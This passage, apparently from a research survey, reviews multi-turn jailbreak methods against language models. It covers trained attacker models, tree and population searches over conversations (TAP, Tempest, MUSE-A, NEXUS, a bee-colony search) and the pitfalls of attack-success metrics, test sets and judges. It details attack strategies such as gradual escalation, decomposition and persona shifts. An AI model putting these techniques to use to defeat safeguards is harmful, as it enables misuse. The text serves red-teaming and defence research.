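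Failed conversations need a different rule, because removing one turn made them succeed only 5.9% of the time. TRACE compares each message with messages at the same point in successful attacks on the same target model. It assigns more blame to messages that are too harmful or too harmless for that point, and to messages that stray from the goal. It can also add a penalty whenever the target model refuses.

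The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B separately against Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They added the rules one at a time.

| Training | Average success rate, one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Equal credit for all messages | 72.4% |
| Removal test for successful conversations | 77.5% |
| Removal test, and separate blame for failed conversations | 81.6% |
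| Both rules, and a penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

Ordinary training with equal credit produced 43 of the 56 percentage points gained, and the more precise rules produced the other 13. The reported confidence intervals do not cover differences between training runs, so repeating the training could change the size of the smaller gains. In the same study, TROJail reached 70.0%, slightly less than training with equal credit, so its additional rewards showed no advantage.

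In TRACE, He and colleagues also question TROJail's second reward, because the attacker's messages in successful attacks did not move steadily closer in meaning to the goal. But TROJail measures the target model's replies, so both findings could be correct.

DialTree, the method of Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, compares alternatives during the conversation. At each point the attacker writes four possible messages, and the target model's reply to each starts a new branch. The program discards branches with badly formatted messages or a change of topic. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if any reply within five turns crosses the judge's threshold, and 0 otherwise.

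Every message in a conversation still receives the same credit, but the branches share their early turns. Suppose two customers have the same conversation until the shopping list, then one asks for quantities and succeeds while the other demands the recipe and fails. The shared messages receive both credit and blame, which largely cancel out, so training acts mainly on the messages after the split.

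The attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned from 397 example conversations and then trained against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In tests it did not use the tree, and with one attempt per behaviour it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of behaviours across 12 target models. In a smaller version of the experiment, training without the tree lowered the success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Keeping the tree but no longer discarding badly formatted or off-topic branches lowered it more, by 25 points.

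Equal credit also caused an unexpected problem in DialTree's training. The attacker has to mark where its private reasoning ends and its message begins. Early in training, most conversations fail, and the procedure penalized these markers along with everything else the attacker had written. The share of badly formatted outputs rose from almost zero to more than 70%. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues fixed this by not penalizing the markers when a conversation did worse than average, while still rewarding them when it did better.

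### Training the target model as well

The attackers described so far train against a target model that never changes. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains attacker and target together so that the attacks improve the target's defence. The attacker, based on the open-weight model Zephyr 7B, first learns from examples in which a thought about the conversation precedes each message. It then attacks the target in three rounds, and both models learn from the results of each round.

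Credit assignment matters for the defence too, because a reply that looks safe may help the attacker three turns later. MTSA therefore takes two possible replies at the same point, continues the conversation from each, and compares the endings for both safety and helpfulness. The target model learns to prefer the reply that led to the better ending. Training also includes harmless requests so that the model remains useful.

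The attacker's average success rate on six models was 58.1% after the first round and 63.9% after the third. Guo, Li and colleagues report that the target model improved on single-turn and multi-turn safety tests without refusing too many harmless requests.

He and colleagues also used their attacks for defence. They used successful TRACE conversations to build about 7,000 examples, each pairing the original reply with a safer one, and trained Qwen2.5 7B to prefer the safer reply. Some examples came from turns that looked harmless but had proved necessary to the attack. In those examples, the safer reply still answered the question but left out details that could help with misuse. After this training, TRACE's success rate fell from 87.8% to 9.4%, and ActorAttack's from 47.2% to 15.7%.

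Without the harmless-looking turns, the rates were 10.1% and 17.6%, so identifying those turns improved safety only slightly. It may have helped preserve the model's abilities, since accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions was 35.6% with those turns and 32.0% without them. TRACE is also an easy test of the defence, which had learned from conversations produced by the same method. Training a new attacker against the defended model, as MTSA does in every round, would be a harder test.

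### Compute, repetition and the judge

Training a TRACE attacker against Qwen2.5 7B took about four hours on four A100 chips, and MJ's main training took almost eleven hours. The published settings imply about 4,200 conversations and 13,000 calls to the target model for TRACE, and about 52,000 calls for MJ. The query-efficiency comparisons in *Not All Turns Matter* and the DialTree paper leave out the training queries. An attacker that works on many target models can be reused, which spreads its training queries over more attacks. Training directly against a commercial model would be harder, because the provider could block an account that sent thousands of hostile messages.

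A trained attacker may also settle on one kind of attack and repeat it, as DeepMind's question-writing model did in 2022. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more wording. Their attacker scored 0.554 without branching, 0.160 with four branches per turn and 0.269 with eight, when similar messages began to reappear. MJ has an optional bonus for successful messages that differ from others in the group. With Qwen3 4B, this bonus made the attacks more varied but lowered the average success rate by one to two percentage points. A tester who wants to find many different weaknesses might accept that loss, but it would count against the method in a ranking by success rate.

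There is also a risk that the attacker learns to satisfy the judge without obtaining the forbidden behaviour. DialTree and MJ reduce this risk by using one judge for training and another for testing. TRACE's main results come from the classifier that also supplied its training reward, so He and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other judges. A version of TRACE trained against two target models together scored 87.1% with the original classifier, 86.0% with Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 77.7% with GPT-4o. In the paper's tables, ActorAttack's success rate rises from 36.6% to 41.2% with GPT-4o, although the researchers write that GPT-4o lowered the rates of all methods. TRACE may therefore have learned some of the training judge's peculiarities. It still outperformed every competing method under all three judges, so this can't explain most of its success.

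### Transfer to other target models

A trained attacker is much more useful if it also works on models it was not trained against. The table shows how much this depends on the target model used in training.

| Method | Trained against | Attempts | Success on training targets | Success on unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROJail | Mistral 7B | 3 | 94.3% | 55.9% |
| TROJail | Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 77.8% | 84.6% |
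| TRACE | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 90.9% | 42.1% |
| TRACE | gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| TRACE | gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| MJ | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| MJ | gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 91.2% | 95.8% |

Xiong and colleagues and He and colleagues conclude that training against a more resistant model produces attacks that transfer better. The averages exaggerate this effect, because an attacker trained on the hardest model is tested only on easier ones. But the pattern also appears when the test model is the same. On Gemma 2, TROJail succeeded on about 71% of behaviours after training against Llama 3.1 and on 40% after training against the less resistant Mistral model.

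An attacker that does well on several unseen models can still do poorly on another. After training against Llama 3.1, MJ succeeded on more than 94% of behaviours against three other small models but only about 14% against gpt-oss-20b. DialTree is a partial exception to the rule about resistant training targets. It trained against a one-billion-parameter model, yet in a single attempt it succeeded on 71% of behaviours against Claude Sonnet 4 and 75% against Grok 4. Its lowest rate was 53.5%, against gpt-oss-20b.

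The credit rule also affects how well an attacker transfers to other models. TRACE's penalty for refusals teaches the attacker what one particular model will refuse. When the attacker was trained against Gemma 3 27B, the penalty raised its success rate on that model from 76.5% to 83.9% but lowered it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.2% to 31.2%. He et al. therefore recommend omitting the penalty when the attacker has to work on other models.

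Most of the unseen targets date from 2025 or earlier. The main exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026. An MJ attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded against it on 98.3% of behaviours with three attempts, averaged over three test sets and three judges. None of these experiments included the leading closed models of late 2026.

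## Searching over many conversations at once

Trained attackers make most of their queries before the attack begins. An attacker without this training can instead make its queries during the attack, using trajectory branching to explore several related conversations at once.

Liu and colleagues define the attack space as the set of all strategy sequences available to such an attacker.

### The size of the attack space

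Suppose the customer has 20 strategies, such as posing as a home cook or guessing the quantities wrong, and can use any of them at each turn. The number of sequences of up to five turns is

20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 3,368,420

A program that can copy a conversation and continue it in several directions would need one query per sequence, because sequences that begin alike share their opening turns. Without copying, it would have to run 3.2 million separate five-turn conversations, or 16 million queries. Attackers in published experiments usually have tens of queries per behaviour. An attacker who can copy conversations and has fifty queries could try about one sequence in 67,000.

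The total depends heavily on the number of strategies, since 10 instead of 20 would give only 111,110 sequences. It also excludes the many ways an attacker can word each strategy and the different answers the target model may give to the same message.

An attacker needs only one sequence that works, so a large attack space isn't necessarily hard to search. If one in 20 sequences works, an attacker who picks at random will find one after 20 tries on average, whether the space contains a thousand sequences or three million. Clever search is most useful when successes are rare and the failed attempts contain clues about where to find them.

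### Breadth-first search, pruning and populations

Breadth-first search tries every conversation of one turn, then every conversation of two turns, and so on. If the target model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, this method will find the shortest successful sequence. But the number of queries grows quickly with each turn. An attacker with only three strategies needs 3 queries for the first turn, 9 for the second and 27 for the third, or 39 in total.

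Pruning reduces the number of queries by abandoning weak conversations. If the customer keeps only the best three conversations after each turn, the three turns take 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 queries. Breadth-first search with such a fixed limit is called beam search. It no longer guarantees success, because a conversation that looks weak at the second turn might have produced the recipe at the fourth.

Population search starts with a few plans for a whole conversation, such as "ask about allergies, then about the smoky taste, then for a shopping list". The program tries them all, makes small changes to the better ones, and replaces plans that have stopped improving with new random ones.

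Pruning and population search both need a score for how promising an unfinished attack is. This is a serious requirement, because experiments with R3 suggest that judges' scores are a weak guide once the target model has started to engage with the request.

### TAP: a tree of prompts

An early and influential tree search looked for single prompts. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites one prompt. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), develops up to ten prompts side by side. It repeats these steps for up to ten rounds:

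1. The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt that the program has kept.
2. An evaluator model deletes the variations that no longer ask for the forbidden behaviour.
3. The program sends the rest to the target model, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the run.
4. The program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores.

If the evaluator deleted nothing in the second step, a full run would use 340 queries. TAP averaged between 12 and 116 queries per behaviour, depending on the target model. On 50 test requests, it succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 24%, but TAP used about twice as many queries. These averages include failed attempts, so they are more informative than the averages for some later methods.

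Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of TAP and repeated the attack on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without deleting off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| One variation per prompt instead of four | 48% | 33.1 |

Leaving off-topic prompts in the tree increased the number of queries and lowered the success rate, because they could fill the ten places and push out on-topic prompts.

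The researchers repeated the version in the last row 40 times and counted any success. If its average query count also includes failures, a failed behaviour used at most about 64 queries over the 40 repetitions, or fewer than two per repetition. Most repetitions must then have ended almost immediately, perhaps because the evaluator had deleted the only candidate, so branching's apparent large advantage over starting again comes from a weak test.

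Like PAIR, TAP sends each prompt to the target model in a new conversation, so its results are evidence about searching for single prompts. All of those results are on models from 2024 or earlier.

### Tempest: a tree of conversations

In *Tempest*, Zhou and Arel (2025) applied the same idea to whole conversations, using a method they first released as Siege. An AI system called Zochi developed the hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and people checked the results and code.

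At each turn, an attacker model writes several possible messages for every open conversation. The program sends them all, and each reply starts a new branch. A judge scores each reply from 0, for a refusal or a safe answer, to 10, for full compliance. Scores in between represent partial compliance, when the target model gives away part of what the attacker wants. The program adds up the scores along each branch:

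Γ = γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_T

where γ_t is the score at turn t. It keeps the branches with the highest totals and continues for up to five turns.

The branches also share information. If the chatbot names the vinegar in one chat and the paprika in another, the attacker can use both facts in all its chats. When a branch does well, the program records the tactics that worked and uses them more often in other branches.

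The total is a questionable guide for pruning. A chat in which the chatbot names the same ingredient three times might score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another might score 0 + 0 + 7 = 7 because the customer spent two harmless turns leading up to the request before getting most of the recipe. The program would rank the first chat higher, and might already have dropped the second, since it discards branches that stay at zero. Tempest therefore favours attacks that get something forbidden early, and could discard those with the slow, harmless openings that Crescendo depends on.

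On 100 behaviours, Tempest succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 97% against GPT-4 and 92% against Llama 3.1 70B. It averaged 44 to 52 queries per successful attack. With one branch instead of five, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97% to 41%.

Zhou and Arel conclude that exploring several paths at once is crucial. However, five branches use far more queries than one. Tempest's 48 queries on GPT-4 are enough for almost ten separate five-turn conversations. If each had a 41% chance of success and all behaviours were equally hard, ten conversations would succeed at least once on more than 99% of behaviours. The true figure would be lower because real behaviours differ in difficulty. Still, the rise from 41% to 97% doesn't show that the branches helped each other.

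The comparison with GOAT is more useful because GOAT starts over after a failure. In the same table, ten GOAT conversations succeeded on 91.6% of behaviours with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 87.9% with GPT-4 and 91% with Llama 3.1 70B. Tempest's lead was about nine percentage points on GPT-4 but only one on Llama.

In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Tempest on two other models, the small open-weight Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. With five branches per turn, it succeeded 73–90% of the time. Adding either of two simple defences that check each turn on its own cut that rate to 2–7%. SAGE also made the models refuse most of the harmless questions in a separate test, while PROACT worked just as well against Tempest and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. X-Teaming, which plans its attacks with several models, still succeeded 17–86% of the time against the same defences.

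Many of Tempest's messages were apparently suspicious enough on their own to give the attack away. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that a safeguard must link related branches because each may look ordinary by itself, though the argument may still hold for a subtler search.

### MUSE-A: playing conversations to the end

Tempest evaluates an unfinished conversation by the replies so far. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, instead runs many conversations to the end and evaluates each choice by how often it led to success.

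Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, used this method in an attack called MUSE-A. At each turn, the attacker chooses among three kinds of move: bringing in related topics, breaking the request into harmless-looking questions, or changing the perspective, for example by speaking as a safety inspector. For a conversation c and a possible move a, the program calculates

UCT(c, a) = Q(c, a) / N(c, a) + λ √(ln N(c) / N(c, a))

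Q counts the successes that followed the move, N(c, a) counts how often the program has tried it, and N(c) counts all visits to that conversation. The first term is the move's success rate so far. The second term is larger for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant λ sets its weight.

Suppose the customer has opened with a question about allergies ten times and succeeded three times, and has opened as a caterer twice without success. With λ = 1, the allergy opening scores 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 and the caterer opening scores 0 + 1.11 = 1.11. The program tries the caterer opening again, because two failures are too few to rule it out. If that opening keeps failing, its second term shrinks and the program returns to the allergy opening.

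MUSE-A tests its progress after each turn by also sending the original forbidden request, with the conversation so far as context, and having the judge score the reply. The customer would copy the chat after every friendly question and ask for the recipe outright in the copy. This measures how willing the conversation has made the chatbot to comply, but it requires two calls to the target model per turn.

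Across five models, MUSE-A succeeded on an average of 28.6% of behaviours from one test set and 37.8% from another. ActorAttack, the best of the other multi-turn methods in the experiment, reached 13.4% and 20.9%. MUSE-A's success rate ranged from 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. Removing any one kind of move lowered its success rate on Llama 3 8B by five to seven percentage points on HarmBench. This shows that the variety of moves helps, but testing the tree search itself would require comparing it with choosing the same moves at random.

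MUSE-A lost its lead when He and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with one attempt per behaviour. Its success rate averaged 21.7%, behind Crescendo (28.7%), ActorAttack (36.6%) and X-Teaming (38.4%). It still beat ActorAttack on Qwen2.5 7B, but on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it succeeded on no more than 8.5% of behaviours in any test set.

Developers can also use the search results to train safer models, because each Q/N ratio estimates how dangerous a turn is, even if the reply at that turn is harmless. Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to answer more safely at the final turns of successful attacks and at risky earlier turns, and MUSE-A's success rate fell from 36% to 1.5%. Ordinary training on safer replies alone lowered it to 3.5%, so the risk estimates added little. The defence was weaker against other attacks. When He and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced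 MUSE-A's success rate to 6.3%, but their own trained attacker still succeeded on 50.9% of behaviours.

### NEXUS: rehearsing the attack

Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues (2025), in *NEXUS*, tried to map the possible attacks before attacking. Their program first builds a network of topics related to the forbidden behaviour, situations in which each topic comes up, and the people, equipment or rules involved. For the sauce, the topics might include fermentation and restaurant supply. The program rejects any topic too close in meaning to one it already has, then turns the network into many short chains of questions.

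The program then rehearses the attack by sending the questions to the target model. A judge scores the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the program measures how close the reply is in meaning to the goal. An attacker model rewrites questions that bring too little progress, and the program deletes weak chains. The final attack uses the best remaining chains, with further rewriting if a question fails.

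The paper's formula for progress is odd. It subtracts the sum of all earlier harmfulness scores from the current one:

ΔH_t = H_t − (H_1 + … + H_{t−1})

A conversation with rising scores of 2, 3 and 4 would have a "gain" of 4 − (2 + 3) = −1 at the third turn, so the program would treat the conversation as failing. The researchers probably meant to subtract only the previous score, as they do when measuring closeness in meaning.

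NEXUS succeeded on 94.8% of behaviours against GPT-4o and on more than 99% against two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo were also more varied than ActorAttack's, with a diversity score of 0.35 compared with 0.27. Variety may matter more than a slightly higher success rate to a tester who wants to find different weaknesses.

However, the rehearsal also queries the target model. Rehearsing thirty chains of four questions three times would take 360 queries before the final attack began. A comparison that counted only the final conversation would make NEXUS appear to need far fewer queries than a method that searches and attacks at the same time.

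Li and colleagues could not determine how much branching contributes to these attacks. They ran controlled experiments on escalation and strategy refinement but found no branching program suitable for removing one component at a time.

### Conversations as paths through a graph

Liu and colleagues describe the whole problem as route planning. In their graph, one node represents the forbidden request and each of the others represents a strategy. Arrows connect the strategies in every possible order, so a plan for a conversation is a path:

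p = v_0 → v_1 → … → v_T

On an ordinary road map, the length of a road doesn't depend on how the driver got there. In a conversation, the value of the next step does depend on the route. A request for a shopping list may work after a question about the smoky taste but fail as an opening. The researchers therefore let the weight of the last arrow, e_T, depend on the entire path before it:

S_T = w(v_0 → … → v_{T−1}, e_T)

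Here w is the harmfulness score of the target model's reply. The attack succeeds when S_T reaches a threshold a, and the aim is to find the shortest path to that threshold.

Standard shortest-path algorithms need fixed weights, so Liu and colleagues compress the history into a progress level between 0 and a. The state of an attack is then a pair (v, s), where v is the latest strategy and s is the progress so far. For example, a customer might have just asked about the smoky taste and obtained about half the recipe. Every message moves the attack from one state to another and counts as one step. The task is to get from (v_0, 0) to any state with progress a in as few steps as possible.

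With 20 strategies and progress levels from 0 to 4, there are about 100 states and 1,620 possible steps between them, instead of 3.4 million sequences. A computer could find the shortest path almost instantly if the effect of each step were known.

The compression works only if the latest strategy and the progress level contain everything that matters about the conversation, and often they won't. Suppose two customers have both just asked about the smoky taste and both know half the recipe, but one has been friendly throughout while the other began by demanding the recipe. They are in the same state in the graph, but the friendly customer may get a shopping list where the other gets a refusal.

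The definition makes this worse because the graph includes any step that worked after at least one history. The shortest path could therefore combine steps from different conversations into a plan that works in none of them. Liu and colleagues write that the reduction turns dependence on history into fixed transitions, but this is an assumption about how language models behave, which their experiments don't test.

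### The bee-colony search

In practice, the researchers never build this graph. They search it indirectly with an artificial bee colony, a population method loosely based on how honeybees look for food. "Employed bees" evaluate the current plans, "onlooker bees" choose good plans and change them, and "scout bees" replace plans that have stopped improving. The steps are as follows:

1. The program creates five or ten random plans of up to three strategies each.
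2. It carries out each plan as an attack and scores the last reply from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (fully harmful).
3. It draws a few plans at random, selects the best of them and repeats the draw several times.
4. It changes each selected plan, either by replacing one strategy with a random one or by adding a random strategy at the end. It then scores the new plans.
5. If a plan has gone unchanged for too long and isn't the best, the program replaces it with a new random plan.
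6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until a plan succeeds or the rounds run out.

Suppose the plan "allergies, smoky taste" gets the customer half the recipe. The program might add "shopping list" at the end, which builds on the progress so far. It might also replace "allergies" with "caterer", which changes the opening and could lose that progress.

A version of Gemma 9B without safety training writes the messages. When a reply is partly harmful, the program extracts the useful information and combines it with the original request to form the next message. In the restaurant example, the customer would mention the ingredients learned so far and ask again.

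The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It replaces the selected plans with the changed versions, even if they score lower, so it can lose its best plan. It also never increases the counter that is supposed to trigger the replacement of old plans, so it never replaces them. The program that the researchers ran may differ from the pseudocode.

### The bound on expected rounds

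Liu and colleagues give an upper limit on how many rounds the search needs on average:

E[τ_a] ≤ sum over levels ℓ from s_0 to a − 1 of 1 / (η_ℓ q_ℓ)

The search starts at level s_0 and succeeds at level a, and τ_a is the number of rounds it takes to get there. At level ℓ, q_ℓ is the smallest possible chance that a round makes progress, and η_ℓ is the smallest number of levels gained when it does. The reasoning is similar to calculating how long it takes to roll a six. Each throw of a die has a one-in-six chance, so the average wait is six throws, and the total wait for several sixes is the sum of the separate waits.

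For example, suppose the attack has four levels to climb, one at a time, and each trial has a 10% chance of progress. With one trial per round, each level takes ten rounds on average, so the attack takes 40. With t independent trials per round, the chance that at least one brings progress is

q = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^t

Five trials give q = 0.41, so the expected number of rounds is 4 / 0.41, or about 9.8. Each round now takes five evaluations, so the total is about 49.

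| Trials per round | Chance of progress per round | Expected rounds | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 41% | 9.8 | 49 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.1 | 61 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.6 | 91 |

Running trials in parallel saves time but not queries. If two of the five trials make progress in the same round, the search still climbs only one level, and the second success is wasted. This holds for any chance of progress p. With t trials per round, the chance q that at least one makes progress can't exceed t × p, so the average number of evaluations per level, t / q, is at least 1 / p. Each evaluation also runs a whole plan, so 49 evaluations of three-turn plans take about 147 queries.

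The calculation shows why keeping partial progress could be valuable. If the attacker had to start again after any failure, all four steps would have to work in a row, and the chance of that is one in 10,000. An attacker who keeps each gain needs only 40 trials on average. Crescendo already keeps its gains within a single conversation by backtracking, so this doesn't require a population of conversations.

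The bound is meaningful only if there is always some chance of progress, the search keeps what it has gained, and the progress levels measure real progress. If the target model always resists a certain behaviour, q is zero and the bound is infinite. The pseudocode also doesn't ensure that the search keeps its gains. Liu and colleagues don't estimate q or η from their experiments, so the bound gives no prediction to test against their results. Purely random attempts would also succeed eventually under similar conditions.

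### The results and what counts as a query

The researchers tested the bee-colony search on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench, a public test set. For comparison, they list results for Crescendo and GOAT with ten conversations of five turns each.

| Target model | Crescendo | GOAT | Bee colony | Bee colony's average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 85.3% | 96% | 27.9 |
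| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 96.5% | 94% | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 91% | 94% | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.4% | 91.6% | 98% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.9% | 87.9% | 90% | 36.6 |

The bee-colony search succeeded on 90–98% of behaviours and averaged 26 queries across the five models. It beat GOAT on four of them, but by only two or three percentage points on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. A version of the StrongREJECT judge based on a small Gemma model scored the bee-colony attacks. If a different judge scored GOAT's, that alone could explain such small gaps.

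Liu and colleagues compare their average of 26 queries with 50 for both Crescendo and GOAT, and conclude that their method is much more efficient. But 50 is the maximum allowed, ten conversations of five turns each, not the average number of queries before a success. An attacker who stops when the attack works will usually use fewer.

The Tempest paper allows a fairer estimate. Zhou and Arel list the same ten-conversation success rates for GOAT on three of these models, along with its single-conversation rate, which was 46.6% on GPT-4. Out of 100 behaviours, GOAT would therefore elicit about 47 in the first conversation, with at most five queries each, and about 41 more in later conversations, with at most 50 queries each. That gives an average of at most about 26 queries per success, while the bee-colony search needed 36.6. On Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives at most 23 for GOAT,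 compared with 27.5 for the bee colony. The claimed saving could be real only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the bee colony averaged 10.3 queries and the upper limit for GOAT is also about 23.

The bee colony program's query limit is higher than its averages suggest. For the three smaller or easier models, the program used five plans of up to three turns and three rounds of changes, which allows about 60 queries. For Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, it used ten plans of up to five turns and five rounds, which allows about 280. If the average of 36.6 queries on GPT-4 Turbo excludes the ten failed behaviours, and each of those reached the limit, the program would have needed about 68 queries per success.

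The paper also doesn't specify which calls the researchers counted. It says the program instructs "the model" to extract useful information from its own reply. If this means the target model, a partly successful turn takes two calls instead of one, and the paper doesn't say whether the average includes the second. It also doesn't say whether calls to the judge count. Judge calls use computing time, but the target model's provider never sees them, so a tester worried about detection could reasonably leave them out.

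The averages also suggest that the attacks may have involved little searching. Trying the first ten random plans takes between 10 and 30 queries if each turn counts as one. The averages of 27.5 and 36.6 on the two harder models are close to that range, so many attacks must have succeeded with the random starting plans or soon after the first changes. The average of 10.3 on GPT-3.5 Turbo is about what five random plans would take. A program that kept generating random plans might therefore have done nearly as well. The researchers didn't test one, although that would have been the most direct way to check whether the bees helped.

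They noticed that the five kinds of harm with the highest success rates also needed the fewest queries, and they contrast this with the common view that higher success takes more effort. This isn't surprising if some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. The trade-off is about how much more effort an attacker needs to succeed more often on the same set of behaviours.

All five target models were more than a year old when the paper appeared in November 2025. The newest, the two versions of Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, and Llama 2 was more than two years old. MUSE-A's poor results on gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, show that a search method can do well on older models and still do poorly on a newer one.

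## How success is judged and attacks are compared

MUSE-A outperformed ActorAttack in the paper that introduced MUSE-A, but ActorAttack did better when another team ran both. Such reversals are common, partly because papers can use "attack success rate" to mean different things.

### What an attack success rate measures

Suppose a tester has a set B of n behaviours. For each behaviour x, the attacker collects a set of replies R(x) from the target model. The judge J returns 1 if a reply achieves the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

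ASR = (number of behaviours x with J(x, r) = 1 for at least one reply r in R(x)) / n

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate, despite its name, is a share of goals rather than of attacks. An attacker who tries to elicit each of 100 behaviours ten times, and succeeds once on 50 of them, has a success rate of 50% even though only 5% of the attempts worked.

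The tester chooses the behaviours, the number of replies and the judge used in the formula. Changing any of these can change the result even when the attack stays the same, and so can changing the target model's settings, including its system prompt, how random its replies are and how long they may be.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the attack success rate to a survival rate in a medical trial. Both rates estimate something more general, which for the attack success rate is the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal under certain conditions. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and both estimates are accurate. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first requirement, however many patients it had.

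### One run or several

Comparisons of jailbreaks are often unfair because one attack gets more attempts than another. ASR@k (attack success rate at k) makes the number of attempts explicit by counting a behaviour as broken if any of k independent runs succeeds. Suppose two chatbots each guard many secret recipes. Every recipe in the first has a 20% chance of leaking in a single run, while half the recipes in the second have a 40% chance and the rest never leak. Both have an expected ASR@1 of 20%, but as k grows, ASR@k approaches 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

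| Runs per recipe (k) | ASR@k, first restaurant | ASR@k, second restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

A tester who ran each attack once would call the chatbots equally safe. More runs can even reverse the ranking. If 60% of the second restaurant's recipes had the 40% chance, its chatbot would look worse than the first's after one run (24%) but much better after ten (60%).

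Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. Making the replies more random left the single-attempt success rate at about 20% over most of the range, but raised the rate of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. More requests now had a small chance of success on each attempt instead of almost none, and a small chance per attempt becomes a large one over many attempts.

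They also re-examined a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 replies per request, while GCG was allowed one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

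Attacks evaluated at the same k can use different numbers of queries. Five runs of R3 can use 100 queries, while five samples in Best-of-N jailbreaking use five. Readers therefore need to know the query budget as well as k to compare attacks.

### Test sets

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the two standard sets in this field, are mainly lists of goals. HarmBench's test set has 400 behaviours, some with a passage of context, and JailbreakBench has 100. Neither requires a conversation, so the attacker must supply one. Studies of multi-turn attacks have used different subsets of HarmBench, with 240, 159 and 90 behaviours, and "success on HarmBench" can refer to any of them.

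Other sets also contain the attacker's messages. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five of these sets, removed near-duplicate requests and counted how many remained.

| Test set | Conversations | Turns | Distinct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 3 | 961 |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 537 | 2–34 | 406 |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 3–10 | 1,078 |
| RedQueen | 56,000 | 1 or 3–5 | 656 |
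| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 2–6 | 2,665 |

The number of conversations in a dataset can be misleading. RedQueen combines 1,400 requests with 40 templates, but fewer than half of the requests are distinct.

Song and colleagues built MultiBreak by collecting requests from 14 earlier datasets and training three language models to turn them into conversations. They tried each conversation on several target models and had several judges score the replies. They kept a conversation if most verdicts were successes, and had another model rewrite it for a second try if the verdicts were mixed. They discarded the rest, retrained the three models on the successful conversations and repeated the process.

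MultiBreak includes only conversations that succeeded against at least one model. This makes it a demanding test, but its success rates can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary attack succeeds, and it omits requests for which every attempt failed. Song and colleagues also calculate these rates by dividing by the number of scripted conversations rather than the number of behaviours, so a request with five scripts counts five times.

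Scripts take few resources to run and are the same for every target model, but they can't adapt to its replies. A script for the sauce might ask how much vinegar to use when the chatbot has never mentioned vinegar. A model can pass such a test because the conversation stopped making sense.

Some test sets also contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found ordinary questions about dating apps and the subscription models of adult websites. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study that introduced the set had cited success rates above 80% for political activities as evidence of a weakness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

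Small test sets add statistical uncertainty. With 100 behaviours and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Many differences between attacks are smaller than that, yet researchers seldom calculate the margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

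### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any reply without one as a success. This takes very little compute, but it also counts gibberish, changes of subject and useless answers as successes.

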